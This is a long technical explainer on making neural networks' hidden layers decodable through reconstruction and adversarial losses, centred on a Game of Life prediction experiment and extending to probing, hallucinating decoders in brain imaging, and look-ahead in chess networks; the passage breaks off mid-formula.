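# Training neural networks so that their hidden layers can be decoded: reconstruction losses and adversarial training

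## What it means to decode a hidden layer, and how training can make it easier

A neural network computes an output, such as an image's label, from an input, such as the image's pixels, in a series of steps. Each step multiplies numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers computed between input and output make up the network's hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers, but it does not directly constrain the hidden layers, which can take any form that leads to the right output. A hidden layer may therefore encode something people would like to know, such as the position a few moves ahead in a game, as several hundred numbers that nobody can read.

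Researchers often try to decode hidden layers after training, by searching the network for content they suspect is there. They can also change the training to make the layers easier to decode. Some attach a second network to a hidden layer and penalize the whole system when the second network fails to reconstruct the input. Others train the attached network to produce realistic pictures, or train the original network on inputs altered to cause mistakes. With any of these methods, it is still unclear whether making the layers easier to decode reduces accuracy, and whether the network uses the decoded content in its computation.

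### Hidden layers, decoders and autoencoders

The encoder is the part of a network from the input to a chosen hidden layer. The task head is the part from that layer to the answer, and the task loss is the error of that answer.

Networks for images are usually convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of a grid, so each number it produces depends on a small neighborhood of the layer below, and the layer keeps the spatial layout of the image. Many of these networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest number in each small patch and discard its position within the patch. A recurrent network applies one layer repeatedly. At each step, the layer takes the previous hidden state, sometimes with new input, and produces the next hidden state. Because the weights are the same at every step, a decoder trained at one step might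 work at another.

A decoder is a network that turns a hidden state into something a person can read, such as an image, a game board or a sentence. Its error is the reconstruction loss, often the squared difference between its output and what it should recover. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the encoder's input. The hidden layer between them is usually narrow, because a linear autoencoder whose hidden layer is as wide as the input can bring the reconstruction loss to zero by copying the input (Le, Patterson and White, *Supervised autoencoders*, 2018).

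### The joint objective

To make a working network's hidden layer decodable, researchers add the reconstruction loss to the task loss as an auxiliary loss. Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, wrote the sum in a form that covers most later work:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(C(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,U(x_i)\Big)$$

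Here *C* is the task loss on input *x* with correct answer *y*, *U* is the reconstruction loss, and the average runs over *N* training examples. The weight λ sets how much the reconstruction loss counts.

The task loss updates the encoder and the task head, and the reconstruction loss updates the encoder and the decoder. Because only the encoder is updated by both losses, λ matters mainly there, where it sets how much weight keeping the input recoverable gets relative to getting the answer right. For a given encoder, λ changes the size of the decoder's training steps but not which decoder is best.

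A decoder's success means something very different when the encoder's weights are frozen than when they are trained too. Zhang and colleagues first froze a trained image classifier and trained only the decoder, which measured what the classifier's hidden layers already held. They then trained all the weights together. This also changed what the hidden layers held, so a good reconstruction after joint training is only weak evidence about the original classifier.

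### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Two quite different training methods carry the word "adversarial", and researchers have tried both as routes to readable hidden layers. One comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), who already noted that people sometimes confused it with the other. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator *G* and a discriminator *D*, trained on opposite sides of one formula:

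$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator learns to give real examples a high probability of being real and generated ones a low probability. The generator makes its examples from random noise *z* and learns to produce ones that the discriminator rates as real.

When adversarial training is used to train a decoder, the decoder replaces the generator and the hidden state replaces the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game ends when the generated examples follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for everything. Because this condition applies only to the outputs as a whole, a decoder could meet it by giving every hidden state a flawless image that belongs to a different input. A discriminator loss therefore rewards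 plausible output, and something else has to make the output correct. The discriminator loss also doesn't have to change the hidden layer. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) used it to update only the decoder of a network that predicts the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

Adversarial-example training involves no decoder at all. An adversarial example is an input with a change so slight that people hardly notice it, which nevertheless makes a network give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against such inputs with the objective

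$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each input, the inner maximization finds the change δ, within an allowed set *S*, that raises the task loss *L* the most. The outer minimization adjusts the network's weights θ to keep the loss low on the changed inputs.

For images, *S* commonly limits how much the value of any single pixel may change. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then bringing the image back into the allowed range. They then trained the network on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one. The formula has no reconstruction term, so if the network's hidden layers become easier to decode, that is a by-product of its robustness.

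### How information can be present and unreadable

A decoder has access to the input only through the hidden layer, which puts a ceiling on what it can recover. Information theory states the ceiling as the data processing inequality. For an input *x*, a hidden layer *h* and any function *t*,

$$I(t(h);x)\le I(h;x)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If a max-pooling layer has discarded the exact position of an edge and no other part of the hidden layer preserves it, no decoder can get it back. The decoder can still draw an edge where edges usually fall, since its weights reflect regularities in its training data. Someone looking at the picture cannot tell that guess from a recovered fact.

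Most decoders also fall short of the ceiling, because the hidden layer holds information in a form they cannot handle. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, and a reader without unlimited computing power learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family 𝒱 of permitted decoders:

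$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to x)=H_{\mathcal V}(x)-H_{\mathcal V}(x\mid h)$$

The last term is the lowest average prediction error that any decoder in the family achieves when given *h*, and the term before it is the lowest average error without *h*. Error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct value. If the family contains every possible function, the difference between the two terms equals ordinary mutual information. For linear decoders scored by squared error, the difference is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

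Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Deciphering a message, for example, raises it from almost nothing. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, argues that it is not a violation, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. The mathematics is the same in both, and the second, more cautious wording fits hidden layers better. An encoder trained with a reconstruction loss can improve either by discarding less of the input or by arranging the same information so that the decoder can read it.

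How much a reconstruction loss changes the way an encoder arranges information in its hidden layer depends on the decoder. In *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning*, Garg and Liang (2020) define an encoder's reconstruction loss as its loss with the best decoder in a given class. If the class is unlimited, a hidden layer that scrambles the input adds no loss as long as it keeps all the information. If the class contains only linear decoders, the same layer could have as high a loss as one that keeps no information. A researcher who wants the layer to be easy for people to read therefore has reason to train with a weak decoder, even though a strong one would produce better reconstructions.

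### A worked example with two bits

Let *a* and *b* be two independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to compute *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The encoder can compute any function of its input. The decoder and the task head are both linear, meaning that each outputs a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant, and we score both by squared error.

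Suppose *a* and *b* are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the hidden layer has two units, one storing *a* and the other *a* XOR *b*. Together the units determine *b*, which equals *a* when the second unit is 0 and the opposite of *a* when it is 1. But a linear decoder can't extract any of this information, because neither unit is correlated with *b*. The best linear decoder gives both units a weight of zero and always outputs 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25, the same as it would be without the hidden layer. A decoder that can also multiply the two units together recovers *b* without error.

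No encoder with two hidden units can make *a*, *b* and *a* XOR *b* all exactly recoverable by linear readouts. The three quantities each have variance 0.25 and are uncorrelated, so they behave like three perpendicular directions, while weighted sums of two hidden units cover only a plane. The fractions of variance that linear readouts recover from the three quantities therefore add up to at most two out of a possible three, which leaves a total squared error of at least 0.25.

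The joint objective decides where. Give the task a weight of 1 and the reconstruction of each input bit a weight of λ:

| The hidden units store | Error on *a* | Error on *b* | Error on *a* XOR *b* | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *a* XOR *b* | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25λ |
| *b* and *a* XOR *b* | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25λ |
| *a* and *b* | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| all three (needs a third unit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

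When λ is below 1, the best two-unit network performs the task perfectly but drops one input bit. It can instead store *a* + *b* in place of a single bit and lose half of each, which gives the same loss. When λ is above 1, the best network reproduces both input bits but outputs 0.5 for every input on its task. The change at λ = 1 is abrupt, and no value of λ gives both perfect task performance and full reconstruction. With a third unit, the network can do both, and λ no longer affects which solution is best.

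The two losses conflict this strongly because the input bits are useless to a linear task head. In other problems, both losses can favor the same encoding. Garg and Liang consider a network that must predict the sum of a list of numbers, with an auxiliary loss for predicting the first number from the rest. The auxiliary loss gives the encoder nothing useful if the numbers are independent, but if they are all equal, it trains the encoder to represent the one number the task requires. Whether an auxiliary loss harms the task therefore depends on spare capacity and on how much the two jobs have in common.

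### Decodable content that the network does not use

A hidden layer with spare capacity can store information that the task head doesn't use, so a decoder can recover a value perfectly even when the output doesn't depend on it. In the three-unit network, a linear decoder recovers *b* perfectly, but the task head uses only the unit that stores *a* XOR *b*, so flipping the unit that stores *b* doesn't change the output. A decoder also recovers *b* perfectly in a network whose hidden layer stores only *a* and *b* and whose nonlinear task head computes the XOR, but there flipping *b* flips the answer.

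Both networks have the same decodability, which is how accurately a given kind of decoder recovers a given content. They differ in whether they use that content. A network uses a content if changing it in the hidden state changes the output accordingly. The joint objective does not reward use, so a network with spare capacity can satisfy the reconstruction loss by storing a copy of its input that the task head ignores.

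Researchers have argued over this gap for years in connection with probes, small decoders trained on finished networks to test whether a layer contains some content. Part of the argument is that a probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read off each word's part of speech from the hidden layers of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorization. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of its own scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe did almost as well on labels that ELMo could not have represented. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.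 Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy and raised its selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently, with slightly higher accuracy on the first layer and higher selectivity on the second.

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to training the network and the probe separately on different tasks, so that the probe's score never takes the network's output into account. Researchers can address this with an intervention, in which they replace, delete or edit a hidden state and observe the output. The interventions Belinkov reviews gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's hidden states in the direction a probe indicated and improved its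 subject-verb agreement, which is evidence that the model used what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from hidden states and found that losing a property could have little effect on the model's performance even when the property was easy to probe for.

A network can also use information that probes fail to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which represent an image as a set of vectors, on counting objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped answers, although probes recovered little of the count. A poor decoding result is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a hidden state.

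An edit to the hidden state may have no effect because the probe found the wrong direction, even if the network uses the decoded content. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested linear probes fitted without a penalty on large weights. The probes decoded their targets, but editing the hidden state along the directions they found did not change the output as it should have. In a finite sample, even a direction that the network ignores correlates slightly with the target by chance, which can improve a probe's accuracy while distorting the direction it finds. Probes with a penalty, chosen by how well interventions worked, largely avoided the problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work showing that an erasure must remove all of the targeted property and leave unrelated ones alone.

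A decoder trained jointly with the network has these same problems, and joint training also changes the encoder's weights to suit the decoder. The decoded content of any network trained to be readable should therefore be tested in three ways. The first is to compare it with a known truth, such as the actual state of a game board, because a decoder can produce convincing output that is wrong. The second is to look for the same content in a matched control, a network that lacks the feature under study but is otherwise as similar as possible. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* for language models that reason in hidden vectors, and found that patterns earlier researchers had taken for signs of the reasoning mechanism also appeared in controls without that mechanism. The third is to intervene on the decoded content and check whether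 the output changes as the content would predict.

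## A network that predicts the Game of Life

Wichers and colleagues ran the most direct test of reconstruction and discriminator losses, on a small recurrent network. The network receives one Game of Life board and has to output the board a few steps later. Its training never includes the boards in between, but the researchers could compute them from the rules and check whether the network's hidden states contained them.

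### The game and the network

Each cell of the grid is alive or dead, and every step updates all the cells at once. A cell with exactly two live neighbors among the eight around it keeps its state. A cell with exactly three is alive at the next step, and every other cell is dead.

A convolutional network needs very few weights to compute one step. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set them by hand. Their network has two filters, each of which computes a weighted sum over a cell and its neighbors, and a second layer that combines the results. The following weights are one choice that works. Let *c* be twice the number of live neighbors, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell will be alive at the next step exactly when *c* is 5, 6 or 7. If *r*(*x*) stands for the larger of *x* and 0, the cell's next state is

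$$r\big(1-r(5-c)-r(c-7)\big)$$

When *c* is 5, 6 or 7, both inner terms are 0 and the result is 1. For any other *c*, one inner term is at least 1 and the result is 0. Three copies of this network in a row predict the board three steps ahead, and the first two copies output the boards in between.

A network can therefore solve the task by computing each board in turn, but training could also lead it to a different solution. The network that Wichers and colleagues trained has three parts, all convolutional. An encoder *E* turns board 1 into a hidden state, a recurrent layer *F* updates the hidden state several times, and a decoder *D* turns the last hidden state into a board. With three steps, the task loss pushes the network toward

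$$D(F(F(F(E(s_1)))))\approx s_4$$

where *s*₁ is board 1, which the researchers generated at random, and *s*₄ is board 4.

For the autoencoder loss, the decoder receives the encoder's output directly, skipping the recurrent layer, and has to return board 1. The loss is the squared difference between the decoder's output and board 1. Wichers and colleagues averaged this loss with the task loss, which amounts to the joint objective with λ = 1.

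After training, they applied the decoder to the hidden states after the first and second updates, hoping to find boards 2 and 3. The logit lens similarly applies a language model's output layer to its earlier layers.

### How well the decoded boards match

To score a network, the researchers rounded each decoded cell to 0 or 1 and compared every decoded board with every intermediate board of the true game. If the game has *k* boards between its first and last, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, and the *n* intermediate hidden states decode to the boards *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the score is

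$$\frac{1}{\min(k,n)}\sum_{p=1}^{k}\sum_{q=1}^{n}f(d_q,b_p)$$

The function *f* is 0 if fewer than 95% of the cells agree. If at least 95% agree, *f* is 1 the first time a decoded board matches that true board and 0.5 if another decoded board has already matched it. The sum leaves out the first and last boards because the decoder was trained on them. Matches count in any order because it isn't obvious which hidden state should correspond to which board when the network and the game take different numbers of steps.

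With three steps, there are two intermediate hidden states and two intermediate boards, so the denominator is 2. In one of the paper's examples, the hidden state after the second update decodes to board 3, but the one after the first update doesn't match any true board, so the score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In another example, both hidden states decode to the same true board. The score is then (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is high for a network that shows only one of the two boards. The score can also exceed 1. If the game takes two steps and the network takes three, there is only one intermediate board, and two hidden states that both match it score 1.5.

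Wichers and colleagues averaged the score over ten thousand games for each training run. These are the results when the network and the game took the same number of steps:

| Steps | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | no | yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | yes | no | 20 | 0.40 |

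With both the autoencoder loss and shared weights, the decoder recovered nearly every intermediate board of the three-step games. Removing either one cut the score by about half. Using one layer instead of three in the encoder and decoder raised the score by 0.14, and using 20 channels (numbers per cell) raised it by 0.09 compared with larger widths. The gain from using fewer layers fits the argument that a weak decoder forces the encoder to arrange its information simply, although the encoder also had fewer layers.

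The 95% threshold is fairly loose. On a 32 by 32 board, the size Springer and Kenyon used, it allows up to 51 wrong cells. A blank board would count as a match for any board with few enough live cells, and a copy of board 1 would count as a match for board 2 if few cells had changed. Wichers and colleagues gave no scores for such trivial answers, so it is hard to say how well they would score. The low scores in the last two rows do show that not every decoder does well on this metric.

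For each run, the researchers scored the network with and without the discriminator loss and kept the higher score, which inflates the averages in the table. Suppose one run scores 1 with the discriminator loss and 0 without it, and another run does the reverse. Each method averages 0.5, but keeping the higher score from each run gives an average of 1. Picking the higher score also requires knowledge of the true boards, which a researcher using the method on a real problem would not have.

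Wichers and colleagues also kept only runs that reached 99% training accuracy on the final board. The table therefore can't show whether the autoencoder loss makes the task harder to learn, because any extra failures it caused would have been discarded. The paper doesn't give the number of discarded runs, which could be large because networks often fail to learn the Game of Life. Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of each size, with separate weights for each step, and counted only perfect prediction as success. About 5% of the smallest networks that can compute one step succeeded, and none of the smallest networks for two or more steps did. For three to five steps, even the widest networks they tried, with up to 24 times as many filters as necessary, failed more than half the time.

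### Why one decoder can work at every step

During ordinary training, the decoder receives only the encoder's output, which it must turn into board 1, and the final hidden state, which it must turn into the last board. It can decode the hidden states in between only if they represent boards in the same way. The autoencoder loss and the shared weights both make this more likely.

Without shared weights, the network has three separate layers. The first can translate the encoder's code into a new one, the second can translate that into another, and the third can translate back into the code that the decoder uses. Neither loss penalizes this. When one layer does all three updates, it has to take its own output as input, so keeping a single code is simpler. But without the autoencoder loss, the encoder can represent board 1 in a code that the decoder can't interpret, and the recurrent layer then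 has to handle at least two codes.

With both in place, the simplest solution is a layer that does to hidden states what the rules do to boards. If *G* is one step of the game, then for every hidden state *h* that occurs,

$$D(F(h))=G(D(h))$$

Updating the hidden state and then decoding it gives the same board as decoding it first and then applying the rules. A network with this property decodes correctly at every step.

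Both losses can be zero, though, even if the intermediate hidden states don't decode to the correct boards. Suppose the hidden state has a few spare channels that count the steps. The recurrent layer could store boards 2 and 3 as negatives, with live and dead cells swapped, and switch back on the last update. The network would have computed every board correctly and both losses would be zero, but the decoder would return the negatives instead of the actual boards 2 and 3. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the network skipped the intermediate boards, and the high scores show what training tends to produce, not what the losses require.

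When the network and the game take different numbers of steps, a layer can't simply apply the rules once per update. With two game steps and three network steps, the mean score over 16 runs was 0.73 out of a possible 1.5. With three game steps and two network steps, the mean over 22 runs was 0.74 out of a possible 1. Both means again use the better of two scores.

Later experiments found similar tendencies on other tasks in looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained such networks to compute running products along a list. The networks worked through the list in order, completing a fixed number of positions per loop, whereas transformers with separate weights for each layer learned to combine positions in parallel. Looped networks trained with as many loops as list items solved one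 position per loop, and those trained with half as many loops solved two. By analogy, a network with two updates for three game steps probably learns to do more than one game step per update, which would leave some board without its own hidden state.

A network with as many loops as steps does not necessarily compute one step per loop. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a looped transformer to follow a path through a graph for eight steps in eight loops. They applied its output layer after every loop, much as Wichers and colleagues applied their decoder. The decoded position advanced mostly one node per loop on some paths and mostly two on others.

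*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the Life experiment. Its networks received the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to predict the node a given number of hops from a starting point. Training included no labels for the intermediate nodes. In most runs with shared weights, probes could decode these nodes one after another across the loops. A 32-layer network with separate weights learned the task only at a lower learning rate or with extra losses on its middle layers. At the lower rate, the intermediate nodes in four-hop questions mostly became decodable only in the last few layers.

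However, shared weights did not reliably produce a code that the network's own output layer could read. For each of the three loop counts that Sesodia and colleagues examined, the output layer gave the current node in only one run. In the other runs it gave only the final answer, even where probes could find the intermediate nodes. These networks had no autoencoder loss, and Wichers and colleagues saw a drop from 0.99 to 0.56 when they removed theirs. Both results fit the explanation that sharing weights encourages step-by-step computation and the autoencoder loss helps put the steps into a code that the existing decoder can read.

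In a larger model, the code can change even within a loop. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that repeats a block of four layers. On arithmetic questions, the fourth layer's output decoded almost entirely to numbers through the model's two closing layers, but to unrelated words through the output layer alone. The reverse was true for the first layer's output.

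### Whether the network uses the boards

Wichers and colleagues trained 15 networks on three-step games and recorded when each decoded board first matched the true one on 98% of cells. On average, boards 2 and 3 reached that level 5,533 and 2,773 training steps before board 4, even though the networks were trained to predict only board 4. The researchers think the networks learned the intermediate boards first because they need them to predict the final one.

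The paper's explanation is plausible, and we would expect this order from a single update rule that gradually improves. If a half-trained layer gets a few cells of board 2 wrong, each wrong cell can affect itself and its eight neighbors on board 3, and the errors spread further on board 4, so board 2 will be the most accurate throughout training. If the network predicted board 4 without computing the earlier boards, we would not expect those boards to appear at all, let alone in this order.

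Still, the decoder might be reading a copy of the board that the network does not use. The recurrent layer has to encode the last board in a form the decoder can read. Because the layer has the same weights at every step, it may encode the board this way after every update, even when nothing reads it. The next update could rely on a second copy in other channels. The network would then compute and use the intermediate boards, but changing the copy that the decoder reads would not affect the output.

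An intervention could settle this, but in a network with shared weights, the most obvious one would repeat a test that the scores already include. A researcher would change some cells of board 2, encode the changed board, replace the hidden state after the first update with the result, and let the network finish. The network would then run two updates on an encoded board, just as it does to produce its decoded board 3 when it receives that board as input. A network that scores 0.99 would nearly always pass, whatever its hidden states normally contain besides the board.

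A more informative test would make the smallest change to the original hidden state that flips one cell in the decoded board. If the network uses the information that the decoder reads, the final board should change as the rules predict. Wichers and colleagues reported neither kind of intervention. Their results show that the boards can be decoded and that the network probably computes them, but not whether it uses the copy that the decoder reads.

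Sesodia and colleagues did intervene on their looped networks. Partway through a computation, they replaced hidden states with those computed for the same cycle but a different starting node, then let the loops finish. In four of five runs of their main network, nearly every answer changed to the one that belonged to the copied state, provided the swap came late enough. In three of those runs, a swap after the second of eight loops was late enough. The hidden state at that position therefore determines the answer.

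It is less clear that the network uses the decoded node itself. The researchers also copied in hidden states from a different cycle. If the hidden state recorded only the current node, the network should have continued from that node along its own cycle. In one run it did so at most 19% of the time, and in the other four the rate was no better than chance. Apparently the later loops also depended on something else in the copied state.

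### Plausible boards and correct boards

The discriminator loss enters after the rest of the training. Wichers and colleagues froze the encoder and the recurrent layer of a trained network and trained the decoder to produce boards that passed as real while keeping the autoencoder and task losses low. They reported the effect for four settings:

| Game steps | Network steps | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Runs | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
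|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | 16 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | yes | 22 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no | 20 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | no | yes | 10 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The hidden states were the same with and without the discriminator loss, so the gains came from better decoding. In the second row, the new decoder could recover boards that the original decoder missed from the same hidden states. The discriminator loss made no difference in networks without an autoencoder loss. Perhaps those networks encoded their intermediate states too differently from anything the decoder could already decode, but the paper doesn't test this.

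The table also shows roughly how much keeping the better of two scores raised the averages in the first table. Three of its settings have the same number of runs as settings reported earlier, so they probably describe the same runs. Choosing the better score raised the average modestly in two of them, from 0.65 to 0.73 and from 0.71 to 0.74, and left the third at 0.40. But the comparison leaves out the three-step setting with both shared weights and an autoencoder loss, so the discriminator's contribution to the 0.99 is unknown.

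In a companion experiment, the same researchers removed the final board from the training target. Their network had to output only the number of live cells on that board. It used an LSTM, a recurrent layer with learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps. This is a harder test, because training on a count puts less pressure on the network to represent the last board in a form that a decoder can draw. To encourage a common code, the researchers also trained the counting part of the network to count the cells of board 1 from the encoder's output. The decoder was trained to reconstruct board 1, with a discriminator loss to make its other boards realistic. It was never trained on the correct later boards.

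The correlation between the decoded boards and the true ones, excluding board 1, averaged 0.79 when the game and the network both took two steps and 0.76 when both took three. Over all seven combinations of step counts, with three to nine runs each, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Without the discriminator loss, many decoded cells were between alive and dead. These correlations are weaker evidence than the matching scores, because a partly correct board still correlates with the true one and successive boards of one game resemble each other. But they suggest that the hidden states can hold recognizable boards even when the task is only to predict a count.

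In both experiments, a decoder could have produced wrong boards that still passed the discriminator. Suppose it always returned the mirror image of board 2. The rules of the game treat left and right alike, so if the first boards are random, mirrored boards are exactly as common as the originals. Even a perfect discriminator could not tell the two sets apart, yet almost every asymmetrical board would be wrong. The other two losses would not necessarily prevent this, because they only test the decoder on the first and last hidden states.

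Such errors have occurred in medical images. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one type of brain scan into another. Half of the original scans showed tumors, and they varied the share with tumors among the real scans used to train the discriminator. With CycleGAN, the share of converted scans that appeared to show a tumor rose and fell with the share in those real scans, because the network added tumors to healthy brains or removed them from sick ones. CycleGAN includes a reconstruction loss, which requires a second network to recover the original scan from the converted one, but this did not prevent the errors. Training with a pixel-by-pixel comparison to the correct scan led to the least distortion, although it also failed on tumors when the training scans contained none.

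A decoder can invent detail without a discriminator if it has learned well enough what realistic images look like. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two methods that use a brain scan to reconstruct what a person is seeing. Both translate the scan into image features and give these to a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic pictures. On the dataset that the methods' developers had used, the results resembled the original images. On another dataset, designed so that the test images belonged to categories absent from training, the pictures were still realistic but much less accurate. Even when the person was looking at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture of something else. An older method without a diffusion model reconstructed both datasets faithfully, so the brain scans contained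 the information.

Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the images. They generated five pictures from each shuffled scan and kept the one closest to the correct image, a selection procedure that one of the two original studies had used. The selected pictures were still convincing. The original dataset contained only about 40 kinds of scene, and many test images nearly duplicated training images, so a few attempts were often enough to produce something similar. Keeping the better of two decoders in the Life experiment is a milder form of this selection.

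*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how little of the brain signal such methods need. It compressed about 14,000 measurements from each scan to 50 numbers before reconstruction. One of the methods that Shirakawa and colleagues examined kept 75% to 100% of its original performance, depending on the measure of image quality. Most of the detail in its pictures came from what the generator had learned about images in general.

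Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, draw a general lesson from cases like these. An output counts as evidence to the extent that it is more likely when the decoder has really recovered the content than when it hasn't. They express this as a ratio:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{convincing}\mid\text{content recovered})}{\Pr(\text{convincing}\mid\text{content not recovered})}$$

In the researchers' illustration, a picture looks realistic 95% of the time if the method works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that the method works. If the test is instead to pick the correct image out of 100 using the reconstruction, a working method might succeed 90% of the time and a failing one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90. The researchers add that a discriminator used in training can't serve as the test, because as the generator gets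 better at producing images the discriminator accepts, the discriminator's output depends less on anything except appearance.

In the Life experiment, comparing the decoded boards with the true ones is the kind of test that Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend. Realism does not count toward the score, and the decoder had no access to the correct intermediate boards during training. A decoder that invented plausible boards would rarely agree with the right one on 95% of cells, unless the boards were nearly empty or barely changing. The rise from 0.15 to 0.71 is therefore good evidence that the discriminator loss helped the decoder recover real content. Scoring each decoded board against the true boards of a different game would measure how often matches happen by accident, but Wichers and colleagues did not report this check.

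This safeguard requires knowing the intermediate states in advance, which is why the researchers chose the Game of Life. The method did not work when they tried it on a chess network, where nobody knows which positions the network considers.

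## Networks that plan in chess and Sokoban

A network that chooses moves in a game might compute future positions to compare where different moves lead. Wichers and colleagues looked for such positions in a chess network built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. They found none, but experiments on other game-playing networks suggest that whole positions may have been the wrong thing to look for.

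### A board decoder on a chess network

An AlphaZero-style network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The two outputs share all but the final layers. During play, a separate search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Wichers and colleagues wanted to know whether the network also looks ahead within its own layers.

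The researchers left the network's weights unchanged and trained only a decoder. The decoder had to convert the output of the first convolutional layer into the current position, and the output of the last shared layer into the position after the network's chosen move. The researchers then applied the decoder to the layers in between.

The decoder often returned something close to the current position, with pieces added or missing apparently at random. In one example, a rook disappeared and a queen appeared. Some layers decoded to positions reachable by a legal queen move, but not consistently, and a discriminator loss didn't noticeably help. Even the queen moves are weak evidence, because a queen on an empty board can reach between 21 and 27 of the other 63 squares, so a decoder that moved the queen at random would fairly often produce a legal move.

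The researchers saw two possible explanations, that the network doesn't search through future positions or that it does so in a form the decoder can't read. They thought the second was likely for neural networks in general. A chess network needs the exact place of every piece in its input, but it might plan in broader terms, such as attacking on the king's side.

A third possibility is that the chess network computed complete future positions in a code that changed from layer to layer, since it had neither the autoencoder loss nor the shared weights that helped in the Game of Life.

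### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence that a chess network can look ahead comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies Leela Chess Zero, an engine that also combines a network with a search program, but it tests the network without the search. Leela's network is a transformer, while Wichers and colleagues tested a convolutional network, so the results can't show what that network was computing.

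Leela represents a position as 64 vectors, one for each square, and updates them in 15 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between squares and compute a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much passes from one to the other. Leela scores a move using only the final vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store future moves in the vectors for the squares those moves involve.

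They tested this on puzzles with a single winning line. To exclude puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve, they discarded those that a weaker version of Leela got right, then kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network solved. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. Leela receives only the starting position, and the test is whether it already represents h4 when it chooses the knight move.

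The probe starts from the landing square of the first move, *t*₁, and predicts the landing square of the third, *t*₃. Leaving out a constant, it computes

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}\big)$$

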